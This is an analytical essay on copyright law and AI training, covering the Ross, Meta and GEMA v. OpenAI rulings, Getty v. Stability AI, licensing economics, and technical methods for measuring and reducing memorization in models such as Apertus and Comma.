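The Ross ruling makes unlicensed copying risky for a developer building a specialised product that competes with the owner of its data. If the owner will not license the data, the alternative is to create it without the owner's material. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* reports Thomson Reuters' argument that Ross could have built its product from the public decisions it already had. That would have meant paying people to write 25,000 questions from scratch. Using a contractor does not reduce the risk much. Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for what LegalEase had copied, so a developer that buys labelled data has good reason to ask how the labellers made it.

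A developer of a general-purpose model has more reason to rely on fair use, because Meta did so and won. But Chhabria explained what authors must prove to win, and the next group to sue will probably bring economists and sales figures. Their evidence will also get stronger as models improve, because a model that writes better novels takes more readers from novelists. A developer that trains without licences in 2026 may have to defend that decision against sales data from later years.

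A modest licence fee can therefore be worth paying even when the developer expects to win. Meta's $100 million, spread over the roughly five million files in LibGen, comes to about $20 a file. Statutory damages start at $750 a work, so a $20 licence costs less than the expected damages if the chance of losing exceeds 2.7%. But few owners would sue, which lowers the expected damages, and Meta couldn't find sellers at any price.

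Chhabria's reasoning also suggests which licences to buy first. He thought news articles, gardening guides and ordinary romance or spy novels were most exposed to competition from AI, and famous novels and memoirs least. The authors with the best claims would then be those with the least bargaining power. He also noted that a developer might configure a model so that it cannot produce text in the form of a book. This could lower the developer's risk without paying anyone, because the model would compete less with authors, but users would lose that feature.

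The rulings differ on whether buying some licences weakens a developer's defence for training on other works without paying. If lost fees count as harm, a signed licence is evidence that a market exists, and every other owner can cite it, so the safest policy is to buy none. In Chhabria's view the existence of a market is irrelevant, so a developer can license the works it values most without damaging its defence. His refusal to count lost fees hurt the plaintiffs, but it may make developers more willing to pay other authors.

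### Small collections and the whole web

Gans's economic model helps explain why licensing could have worked in one of these disputes but not the other. In it, copyright clearly helps only when a developer can deal with identifiable owners in advance. For AI models trained on the whole web, according to Liang and Lu, Gans suggests letting developers train first and letting owners who are harmed seek compensation afterwards.

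The cost of negotiating explains most of the difference. Suppose a book is worth $60 to a developer and the author would accept $20. Both would gain from a deal, but they won't make one if lawyers and emails cost $500 a book. If one organisation could license 10,000 books in a contract that cost $50,000 to negotiate, the cost would fall to $5 a book and the deals would be worth making. These numbers are invented, but Meta faced much the same problem. It could identify the books and had the money, but the rights were scattered among thousands of authors.

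Ross, by contrast, needed a licence from only one owner, Thomson Reuters, which it had already contacted. Thomson Reuters still refused, since an owner has little reason to license its material to a company that intends to replace it.

American law has no close equivalent of Gans's compensation rule. Chhabria's dilution test also depends on who was harmed, but an author who proves enough dilution defeats the fair use defence and can claim statutory damages that need not reflect lost sales, while an author who proves slightly less gets nothing.

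### Whether licences favour the richest developers

Meta told Judge Chhabria that requiring payment for training data would badly harm the public by holding back AI. He called it "ridiculous" to think that adverse rulings would stop the technology, given how much companies expected to earn from it. He thought they would pay for books or use ones out of copyright, and that progress might be somewhat slower.

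That argument works against Meta, but it does not necessarily work against smaller companies. A collection of licences costing $100 million would be negligible in Meta's forecasts, but a start-up that has raised $10 million could not buy it. If every developer needed one, the largest companies would pay and face fewer competitors. Owners could also refuse to license to rivals, as Thomson Reuters did, or sell exclusive rights to the highest bidder. A group of newer legal research companies sided with Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

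Rights holders reply that developers can already buy training data. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, said that Ross's copying undermined an established licensing market. Chhabria expected such a market to grow for books too, especially if developers had no free alternative, with publishers acquiring the rights from their authors and selling them in bulk. Fees could be set as a share of revenue, which would cost a start-up very little in its early years.

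Relying on fair use also favours rich developers. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Ross shut down in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, years before any court had ruled on its defence. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz case and keep growing. A start-up may be safer with a clear licence at a predictable price than with a strong legal argument it cannot afford to make in court.

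The reply is weakest when the owner refuses to sell a licence. A compulsory licence would deal with that, since the law would set a fee the owner would have to accept, as American songwriters already must when someone records a cover version. But a rule that only requires permission would not have helped Ross, because Thomson Reuters had refused to give it a licence.

Licensing makes training safer than relying on fair use in one respect, because a contract that lists the works and the terms records where the data came from. It does not stop a model from memorizing those works. Meta addressed regurgitation with mitigations that needed no licence.

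## Whether a model contains copies (GEMA v. OpenAI and Getty Images v. Stability AI)

Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorized the plaintiffs' books and still allowed the training, because nobody alleged that Claude had shown a user an infringing passage. American judges can do this because they weigh the fair use factors together. European copyright laws have no such general defence, so a developer needs permission for every copy unless a specific exception covers it. A European case can therefore depend on whether the trained model is itself a copy.

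Two courts ruled a week apart on whether a model contains copies of its training data. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. On 11 November, a Munich court held that two of OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics.

### Nine songs and a few short questions

GEMA, the German music rights society that later won a case against Suno, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The facts of the case come from the judgment of the Munich regional court (LG München I), *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

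GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, then for its chorus and verses. For some tests they built a custom version of the chatbot, told it that it was an expert on lyrics, and switched off its web search, so the words had to come from the model. ChatGPT returned most of five songs. For the other four it returned a verse, a chorus or a few lines word for word, with invented lines around them. It reproduced only 15 words of "Männer" exactly, but the judges held that those words alone were original enough for copyright.

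OpenAI replied that a user can provoke a chatbot into producing almost any text. To prove it, the company's lawyers asked ChatGPT 13 questions with one-word answers (one asked for the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup) and told it to join the answers together, which produced 13 words from two of the songs. The judges thought this supported GEMA, because OpenAI's lawyers had needed a clue for every word, while GEMA's lawyers had supplied little more than a title.

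### How a lyric can be in the parameters

OpenAI's main defence was that its models contain no lyrics, only what they learned from all the training data about how words relate to each other. The judges left open how memorization works inside a model, because they thought the legal question did not depend on it. Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to human senses, directly or indirectly.

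The Munich court compared the model to compressed files to decide whether the lyrics were fixed in it. An MP3 file discards part of the original recording, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file, yet both are accepted as copies. The court therefore concluded that it did not matter that no engineer could point to the parameters that held a particular line. It also found the lyrics perceptible because people could read them using a chatbot and a screen, just as they can hear an MP3 using a music player.

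In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the judges treated simple prompts only as proof that the model had memorized the works. They wrote that a work would still be a copy if recovering it took special knowledge or full access to the parameters. This goes further than Lemley and Cooper's prediction that American courts will find a copy in a model only where the work is easy to extract. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* describes the ease of prompting as central to the ruling, but it was central only to the evidence.

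OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns, unless the owner has reserved the right. The judges accepted that the exception applies to AI training, but only to the copies a developer makes while assembling the training data. It does not cover lyrics that stay in the model's parameters afterwards, because those copies serve no further analysis. OpenAI had said that it never designed its models to reproduce training data, and the judges concluded from this that it could not have made these copies for the purpose of mining.

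The judges then warned that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current techniques, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the same passages more hopefully, arguing that the ruling confirms the exception for AI training as long as the training does not lead to memorization. Under both readings, a developer has to show that its training does not lead to memorization, but they differ on whether any developer can show this.

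### Stable Diffusion in London

Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It began with claims about training and about outputs, but abandoned both because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. That left a claim for what UK law calls secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in infringing copies. (It is not the American doctrine at issue in the Cox case.)

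Under the UK statute, an imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stability had copied its photographs to produce the weights, and that the weights were therefore an infringing copy even if they contained no photographs. By that argument, if a painter photocopied a hundred photographs to study them and then painted an original landscape, the landscape would also be an infringing copy.

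Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim that the model was an infringing copy. On the evidence, its weights had never contained or stored any infringing copies of Getty's photographs, and she held that something that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

Getty had some evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized its trademark, though not its photographs. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Getty's lawyers got the model to reproduce the mark with prompts that matched the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions. The mark appears on many Getty pictures, and repetition is one of the main causes of memorization.

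| | GEMA v. OpenAI | Getty Images v. Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Stable Diffusion |
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| Question about the model | Whether training had copied the lyrics into it | Whether it was an infringing copy on arrival in the UK |
| Evidence | Short questions brought back recognisable lyrics | The weights had never stored the photographs |
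| Result | The models contain copies | The model is not an infringing copy |

The two rulings conflict less than this suggests. Smith's decision depends on her finding that the weights held no photographs, and she did not have to say what would follow if a model could reproduce a whole song. The Munich judges gave no reason to think that a model is a copy of a work nobody can recover from it. A judge could accept both decisions by first asking whether the model has memorized the particular work, and the outcome would then depend heavily on how one measures memorization.

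### Measuring memorization

The test that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran on *Harry Potter* multiplies the probabilities that a model gives to each correct token. Suppose the prompt is "It was the best of" and the true continuation is "times, it was", which is four tokens including the comma. If the model gives them probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 98%, then

$$p = 0.99 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.98 \approx 0.83$$

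and the model will produce the phrase in about 83 of every 100 attempts. For an ordinary sentence it has never seen, the four probabilities might be 30%, 20%, 10% and 40%, which multiply to 0.24%. The gap grows quickly with length, which is why the researchers could set their threshold for a 50-token continuation as low as 0.1%. At that probability a user would need about a thousand attempts on average to get the passage.

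That calculation assumes that the chatbot picks each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the system always takes the most likely token. Suppose a model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 60%. At temperature zero it recites the whole passage every time, because the correct token is always the most likely one. With random choice, the same weights have a 0.6⁵⁰ chance of producing the passage, or about one in 120 billion, which is far below the 0.1% threshold. GEMA made a similar point in Munich, arguing that the randomness in ChatGPT's answers came from OpenAI's design choices and was not part of the model.

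The length of the test also matters. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a shorter test, in which the model is given 40 tokens and must predict the next 10 exactly. Ten tokens are only about seven words, so a model could pass by completing a stock phrase that no one owns. A 50-token test avoids most such cases, but it is probably too long to detect copying of the 15 words of "Männer" that the Munich judges protected. Neither test distinguishes protected expression from facts or boilerplate, a limitation Wei and colleagues acknowledge in their own measures.

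Cooper and colleagues found that memorization varied widely between books and between models. So if a memorized work is a copy, whether a model contains a copy depends on the model and the work.

Critics object that such tests give the model part of the answer. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* points out that the researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with other passages from the book. This objection is reasonable when a test supplies 50 tokens to recover 50 more, but it is much weaker for *Harry Potter*, which Llama 3.1 70B reproduced from a few opening words.

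The same method is harder to apply to commercial chatbots because their developers keep the weights private and reveal few of the probabilities, but researchers have recovered training data from them by other means. The Munich judges cited a 2021 study in which Carlini and colleagues found more than 600 word-for-word samples of training data in the output of OpenAI's GPT-2 and confirmed them with the company. The judges also cited a 2023 study in which researchers recovered a substantial amount of training data from the later GPT-3.5 Turbo. They concluded that OpenAI had known about the problem since 2021 at the latest and had therefore acted at least negligently.

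### Whether memorization is copying

Scholars disagree about the ruling, according to lecture slides on the case by the German law professor Achim Förster (2026). Hofmann finds it convincing at its core, while Peukert objects that the parameters do not represent any particular work. In *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, Frosio (2025) argues that the judges misread how machine learning works and mislabelled memorization as reproduction.

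The economist Tyler Cowen raised the same objection to the *New York Times*'s similar claim against OpenAI. He joked that the newspaper should sue the toothpick company, because if you measure a toothpick precisely enough, write its length in binary and translate that into English, you can find the day's lead article in it. On this view, all the copying comes from the prompt.

Cooper and Grimmelmann, who quote the joke, reply that a model is unlike a toothpick because training has made some outputs far more likely than others. Someone can get the article from the toothpick only if they already have the article and know where to look. GPT-4, given the start of a *Times* investigation into taxi medallions, reproduced hundreds more words with only scattered differences. A fair test is to compare what the user put in with what came out. By that test, OpenAI's riddle resembles the toothpick because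 the user had to supply what came out, while GEMA's questions drew out text the user had not supplied.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* offers better objections than the toothpick. It compares a model to an encrypted PDF whose key everyone has lost. The file holds as much information as the readable version, yet it is arguably not a copy, because nobody can get the work out. Scientists can also use brain scans to partly reconstruct images a person has seen, but few people would conclude that the brain contains copies of them. In both cases the information exists, but the object does not include the means to retrieve it. The article therefore argues that researchers and courts should judge outputs, where they can check whether protected expression has reached anyone.

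The comparison to an encrypted file is a good reason to doubt the broadest part of the Munich ruling, under which a model contains a copy of a work even if only someone with full access to the parameters could recover it. It does not help OpenAI with GEMA's nine lyrics, since anyone with a free account could retrieve those by asking. The comparison to a brain is weaker. A person may remember a poem without infringing copyright, but a company can install a model on thousands of servers and sell subscriptions to it, which it cannot do with a person's memory.

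The same article argues that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model that rewrites a novel in new words may infringe by taking its characters and plot, without memorizing any passage. Memorizing a boilerplate legal clause, however, may infringe nothing. Both points are right, so a low memorization score does not prove that a model is safe to release.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* describes mathematical results from learning theory showing that, for some problems, a model cannot learn well without retaining information about its training data. These results do not show that the model must retain the wording. If learning from song lyrics did require retaining their wording, the Munich judges' warning would apply, and the exception would not cover training on copyrighted works.

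### Memorization as a training choice

Cooper and Grimmelmann also reply that memorization follows from training choices, so a developer can change the model as well as filter its outputs. How practical it is to change the model depends on the design of the model and the data. They take no position on who should win the lawsuits, and their account of memorization is compatible with several legal rules.

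Wei and colleagues propose one such rule for American courts, called fair learning. A judge would ask whether a particular training decision substantially increased what the model memorized, much as a judge in a product liability case asks whether a design choice made an injury more likely. Their test case was Pythia, an open-source model trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources. The Pile's makers had repeated the sources they considered better, so Pythia was trained on Wikipedia up to three times.

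The effect of repetition can be tested cleanly in Pythia because the makers of the Pile held back some documents at random. The researchers could compare how well the model predicted documents it had seen with how well it predicted similar, unseen documents from the same source. Because the split was random, a difference between the groups must come from the training. The choice of sources was not randomized, so the researchers could report only correlations for it.

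Under the proposal, a judge need not decide whether a model "is" a copy, the question that divided the Munich court and its critics. A developer that removed duplicates and tested for memorization would have a better fair use defence than one that trained on a novel five times to improve its model's prose. The proposal is hard to apply to most commercial models because their developers publish neither their training data nor their training decisions. The researchers could examine Pythia because its makers had published everything. The *New York Times* alleges that its articles got extra weight in training, but it can't test that from outside.

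### What each answer asks of a developer

The Munich court made two orders, one against copying the lyrics in outputs and one against copying them in the models. A filter that caught every line of "Männer" would satisfy only the first. To comply with both, a developer must license the lyrics, keep them out of the training data, or train in a way that does not store them. Engineers have worked on methods for the last, and the developers of Apertus and Comma used them. If only outputs can infringe, a filter like the one in Anthropic's dispute with music publishers may be enough. Smith's ruling gives some support to that approach for models that store no copies, but Getty dropped its claim over outputs, so she did not decide what liability a UK developer has when a model outputs copied material.

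The Munich court refused OpenAI's request for six months to adjust, because GEMA had sent a warning letter on 6 November 2024 and OpenAI had said that it could train a new model in six months. Each breach of the order can bring a fine of up to €250,000. OpenAI must also disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from doing so, and it owes damages.

An order to stop using a model can cost a developer far more than the works are worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine lyrics would normally license for €10,000 and that replacing the model costs €50 million. Once the model exists, the owner of the lyrics can ask for much more than €10,000, although German law requires collecting societies such as GEMA, but not novelists, to license on reasonable terms. The developer could have avoided this by deleting nine texts from the training data before training. A rule like Munich's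 therefore rewards developers who look for memorized works early, and the same checks would catch memorized personal data.

Still, a filter would have helped OpenAI in practice. GEMA proved that the models contained the lyrics by getting ChatGPT to recite them. If ChatGPT had refused every request for song lyrics, GEMA would have lost its simplest evidence, although the copies would have remained in the parameters and still infringed under the Munich rule. The judges mentioned other ways to detect memorization, such as measuring how certain a model is about each token, but that requires some access to the model's probabilities. Outsiders can measure memorization much more easily in an open-weight model, so the rule may fall hardest on developers who release their weights.

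It is too early to credit the ruling with any change in training. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025, six months before the judgment, and introduced GPT-5 in August. GEMA's evidence concerned only two models older than GPT-5. OpenAI told the court that it treated regurgitation as a rare bug that it was always working to fix.

### The appeals and the Court of Justice

OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The same chamber of the lower court ruled in GEMA's case against Suno on 31 July 2026. That ruling covers six compositions and again treats memorization in the model as reproduction, according to Conventus Law. The judges also took jurisdiction over Suno's training in the United States under a special rule for collecting societies, applied American copyright law to it and rejected fair use. The ruling does not bind American courts, and Suno can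 appeal. Suno retired its older models six weeks later, but it had promised Warner the year before that it would.

In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She thought the appeal had "a real prospect of success" (quoted in Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*) and that the point could have far-reaching effects on software as well as AI models (Tobitt (2025)). Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK because of how its developer made it, even if it had memorized nothing. Developers who wanted to sell in the UK could not then rely on reducing memorization, and would need to consider every work they copied abroad.

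*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites, says that Google trained its Gemini models on the sites' articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training, and the Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026 (Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*).

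On 3 November the Advocate General, a senior adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges, advised the Court to leave the training questions unanswered. Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The publishers' special right covers "online use" of a press publication, and he concluded that training is not such a use. But he thinks Google's chatbot Gemini may in some circumstances infringe publishers' rights when it fetches news articles in real time and reuses them to answer a question.

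Szpunar discussed training anyway, and warned that some of his views were provisional. He accepted that training involves copying, considered the trained model separately, and found that applying the mining exception would neither conflict with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably prejudice their owners. His view is more favourable to developers than that of the Munich judges, who thought that memorized copies did lasting damage to owners' interests. The judges had cited a 2018 opinion by Szpunar for their definition of a copy.

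Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* listed the case as still under deliberation. If the Court follows his advice, it will not decide whether a model's parameters can be a copy. The Munich appeal judges could then refer that question to the Court, in a case where the developer has already agreed that the works were in the training data.

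## Suppressing memorization and using only permitted data (Apertus and Comma)

Before the Munich court ruled against OpenAI, two research groups had tried to build models that train only on permitted text or memorize less of their training text. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus, a family of language models, in September 2025. A team led from the University of Toronto had released Comma, a pair of smaller models, in June 2025. Both groups published their data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can check far more about these models than about Claude or ChatGPT.

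### Applying opt-outs to old data

A website owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) describes a rapid rise in such blocks from mid-2023. But a new block doesn't remove pages that crawlers have already copied, and developers who honour opt-outs usually follow the file as it stood on the day of the crawl.

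Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that they applied opt-outs retroactively. They ranked websites by how much text each had contributed to two large web collections, and took the top million sites in English and the top million in other languages. Then they fetched each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file blocked any AI crawler on their list, they deleted all text from that site back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

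The rule treats silence as consent, so sites that have gone offline or are too small to make the ranking stay in the data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe their data as extensively filtered for copyrighted material, but copyright covers most recent web pages, whether or not their owners have posted a robots.txt file. The filter removes only the text of owners who objected. The EU's text and data mining exception works in much the same way.

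An opt-out also covers only the owner's site. Fan and colleagues searched a web collection for documents that shared 50 consecutive words or tokens with *New York Times* articles. Honouring opt-outs cut the share of such documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches came from sites that had republished the newspaper's text.

Later objections are harder to honour. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, continues the training of the first version, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The team can filter the new data by the latest opt-outs, but the model keeps what it learned earlier from sites that objected after January 2025. In the model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative promises to respect opt-outs retroactively "where possible".

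### Only openly licensed text

Comma's developers, by contrast, left a text out unless they had evidence of permission. They accepted works in the public domain and works whose licence lets anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, and rejected licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025, *The Common Pile v0.1*). Their collection, the Common Pile, holds eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, US government documents, patents, court decisions, books published before 1929, code, and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

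Checking the licences was difficult because people often repost other people's work under a licence they have no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering, and they dropped several well-known sources where they could not rule it out. They searched the open web for pages with a Creative Commons notice, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, since a notice may cover only one photograph on the page. They also excluded text generated by language models trained on unlicensed data. Universal and Sony make a similar complaint about Suno's v6.

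They also point out that a licence on a collection does not cover the documents inside it. One of their examples is FineWeb, which supplied much of Apertus's English text. Swiss AI Initiative (2026), in the public summary of Apertus 1.5's training data, describes the chosen datasets as fully permissive. If that refers to the licences on the collections, the web pages in them may still not be permissively licensed.

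Comma's permissions have gaps too. Most people who chose an open licence years ago were not thinking of AI training. Many open licences also require credit to the author, which is hard to give because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer back to the training texts that shaped it.

### What the restrictions cost

Fan and colleagues ran the best-controlled test of how much respecting opt-outs hurts a model's performance. They trained two identical models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on a web collection and the other on the same collection without the sites that had opted out. Over ten standard benchmarks, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%. The second model's lead comes from one noisy benchmark, and it trails by about 0.3 points on the other nine, so the two were practically equal. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers also made almost no difference. They think republished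 articles and other sources made up for the missing data.

The losses were in narrower areas. The filtered model was worse at facts from tables and lists and at spotting claims altered to mislead it. When the researchers continued training a filtered model with opted-out medical sites added back, its medical knowledge improved.

Neither version of the data in this test contained a large library of recent books. Meta tried to license such books, so it evidently expected them to add something that web pages did not. The near-zero loss in performance therefore applies only to leaving out websites that object, and the effect of leaving out modern books has not been measured.

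Comma comes closer to measuring it, because its books are nearly all old. The team trained two Comma models with seven billion parameters each, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The one-trillion-token model beat models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It did well on exam questions and programming but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because the Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. The two-trillion-token model performed about as well as Llama 2.

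Those competing models date from 2023 and early 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is only slightly larger than Comma but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most benchmarks. Kandpal and colleagues include it as an upper bound rather than a fair match, but the Common Pile couldn't support a training run that long. At about four bytes a token, its eight terabytes come to roughly two trillion tokens before filtering, and the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion after filtering.

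Apertus had far more data. Its two models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and each was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The table compares the larger one, before any chatbot training, with three other models. Of those three, only OLMo 2 is also fully open, with published data.

| Model | General language tests, average of six | Exam questions in English (MMLU) | Exam questions in 44 languages (INCLUDE) |
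|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 65.2% | 57.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7% | 71.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 83.3% | 69.7% |

Apertus keeps up with rival models on general language but falls well behind on factual knowledge. The data rules may explain part of this, but other choices surely matter too. About 40% of the training text was not in English, and the team suspects that it set the 70B model's learning rate too low. Apertus's chatbot versions also lag in mathematics and coding, partly because they were not trained with the reinforcement learning that most rivals use for those skills.

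A specialist at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which also builds on Apertus, told Ibrahim that full openness rules out some data, which affects performance.

### Removing duplicates

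Developers can also reduce memorization without giving up any sources. The simplest method is to delete duplicates, since repetition encourages memorization.

Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams, which are runs of 20 consecutive words or tokens. A 1,000-word document contains 981 such runs, and changing one word in the middle alters 20 of them. Two copies that differ in four scattered words still share about 92% of their runs and count as duplicates, but copies that differ in five share 89.8%, so both stay in the dataset. The test also compares whole documents, so it misses a poem that a hundred different essays quote in full.

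Repeating documents a few times in training may add little memorization. In a randomized test on Pythia, Wei and colleagues compared up to 1,000 training documents from each source with up to 1,000 held-back ones. Even for sources that the model had seen up to three times, memorization differed only slightly between the two groups, and much less than it differed between sources. If that holds for other models, the *New York Times* would need to show more than extra weight on its articles to prove that OpenAI's training caused memorization.

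The researchers compared averages, which can hide a few memorized documents. Copies of the held-out documents may also have been in the training data, which would make the two groups look more alike. Wei and colleagues do not generalize from Pythia to other models.

They also estimated what would happen if a whole source were missing. Retraining Pythia 22 times was too expensive, so they counted how many similar snippets each source had in the rest of the data and used that count to predict how well the model would know the source without its own documents. By this estimate, the model would have known most sources, including the pirated Books3, nearly as well. The exceptions were FreeLaw, a collection of court opinions, and PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, because little else in the data resembles them. This evidence is much weaker than the randomized test because it rests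 on 22 data points and the count did not track verbatim memorization, the measure closest to copying.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, changed the training objective itself. In ordinary training, the loss is an average over every token of the penalty for giving the real next token a low probability. Their Goldfish objective leaves some tokens out of that average:

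$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens in the passage, and the last term is the probability that a model with weights *θ* gives to token *x*ᵢ after reading all the tokens before it. *G*ᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it is skipped, and |*G*| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads a skipped token as context for the tokens that follow, but training never corrects its prediction of the skipped token. If it later generates the passage, it has to predict each skipped token from general patterns in the language, and a wrong prediction usually makes the rest of the text diverge from the original.

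Suppose training skips one token in four. A 50-token passage then has about 12 tokens that the model never learned. If it has memorized the rest perfectly and guesses each missing token correctly half the time, the chance of a perfect copy is

$$0.5^{12} = \frac{1}{4096}$$

or about 0.024%. That is well below the 0.1% at which Cooper and colleagues counted a passage of the same length as extractable. The protection depends on how predictable the text is. If the model could guess each gap 80% of the time, as it might in a stock legal clause, a perfect copy would appear about once in 15 attempts.

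The method fails if training skips different tokens each time a passage appears. With random skipping, a model that saw the passage ten times would have about a one in a million chance of missing any given token every time. Hans and colleagues therefore feed the previous 13 tokens into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Training skips the next token if the number falls in the lowest quarter of the range. If the hash used fewer tokens, such as seven, the model might never learn to produce the last word of a common name like "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

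They tested the method under extreme conditions by training a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. With the ordinary objective, the model memorized 84 of the articles word for word. When the objective skipped one token in four, it memorized none. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 passages, each repeated 50 times, into 20 billion tokens of training data. The Goldfish model reproduced these passages hardly better than a model that had never seen them.

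Benchmark scores barely changed, but the model learned more slowly because fewer tokens counted toward the training loss. To match ordinary training on 20 billion tokens, the Goldfish model had to read 26.7 billion. *Democratizing AI* (2025) extended the test to models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, leaving half the tokens out of the loss. Exact copying fell to about the level measured on text the models had not seen. Copying rose slightly in the largest model, which had probably memorized some of the test articles before the experiment.

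Hans and colleagues do not guarantee protection against a determined attacker. When they searched through 30 candidate continuations at once, skipping one token in three still prevented leaks, but skipping fewer tokens let more text through. An outsider could also still identify documents used in training. One test found more than 60% of them while wrongly flagging one unseen document in a thousand. This weakness is useful to authors, because a test may still show that a developer used their book even if the model cannot reproduce it.

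### What Apertus memorized

The Apertus team chose a much lighter setting, skipping only 2% of tokens (about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens) and using the previous 50 tokens to decide which. In theory, this protection is also much weaker. A 50-token passage has one gap on average, so a model that had memorized everything else and filled gaps correctly half the time would still produce a perfect copy in about 60% of attempts. The 15 words of "Männer" that the Munich court protected would probably contain no gap.

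The measured protection was better than that. Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted thousands of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, into the training data between one and 128 times. They then gave each model the start of a passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original using Rouge-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how much of the original appears in the output in the same order. Both models averaged about 0.18, the same as unrelated text, even for passages they had seen 128 times. The longest copied run was about 1% of the passage. For a rough comparison with ordinary training, *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that an ordinarily trained eight-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures, while models trained with 2% of tokens skipped stayed below 0.4.

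Gaps 50 tokens apart should still let the model copy runs of about 50 tokens, so the spacing alone does not explain the result. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens stops the model from tying a whole passage to its opening words, which usually trigger recall. The size of the training data may also have helped, since 128 copies of a passage are a tiny part of 15 trillion tokens. Training a second 70B model with the ordinary objective could settle this, but it would be extremely expensive.

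The method failed on 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, and those 22 scored 0.7 or higher. All of them came from famous works such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible, which appear all over the web in slightly different versions. Project Gutenberg breaks its lines about every 21 tokens, and other sites break them elsewhere. Every 50-token stretch includes a line break or two, so its hash differs between versions and training skips different tokens in each. The chance that it skips a given token in both is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500, so two versions are enough to teach the model nearly the whole text.

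Hans and colleagues had warned about near-duplicates and recommended standardizing text before hashing. Ignoring line breaks would probably have prevented some of these failures, but not those caused by a changed word.

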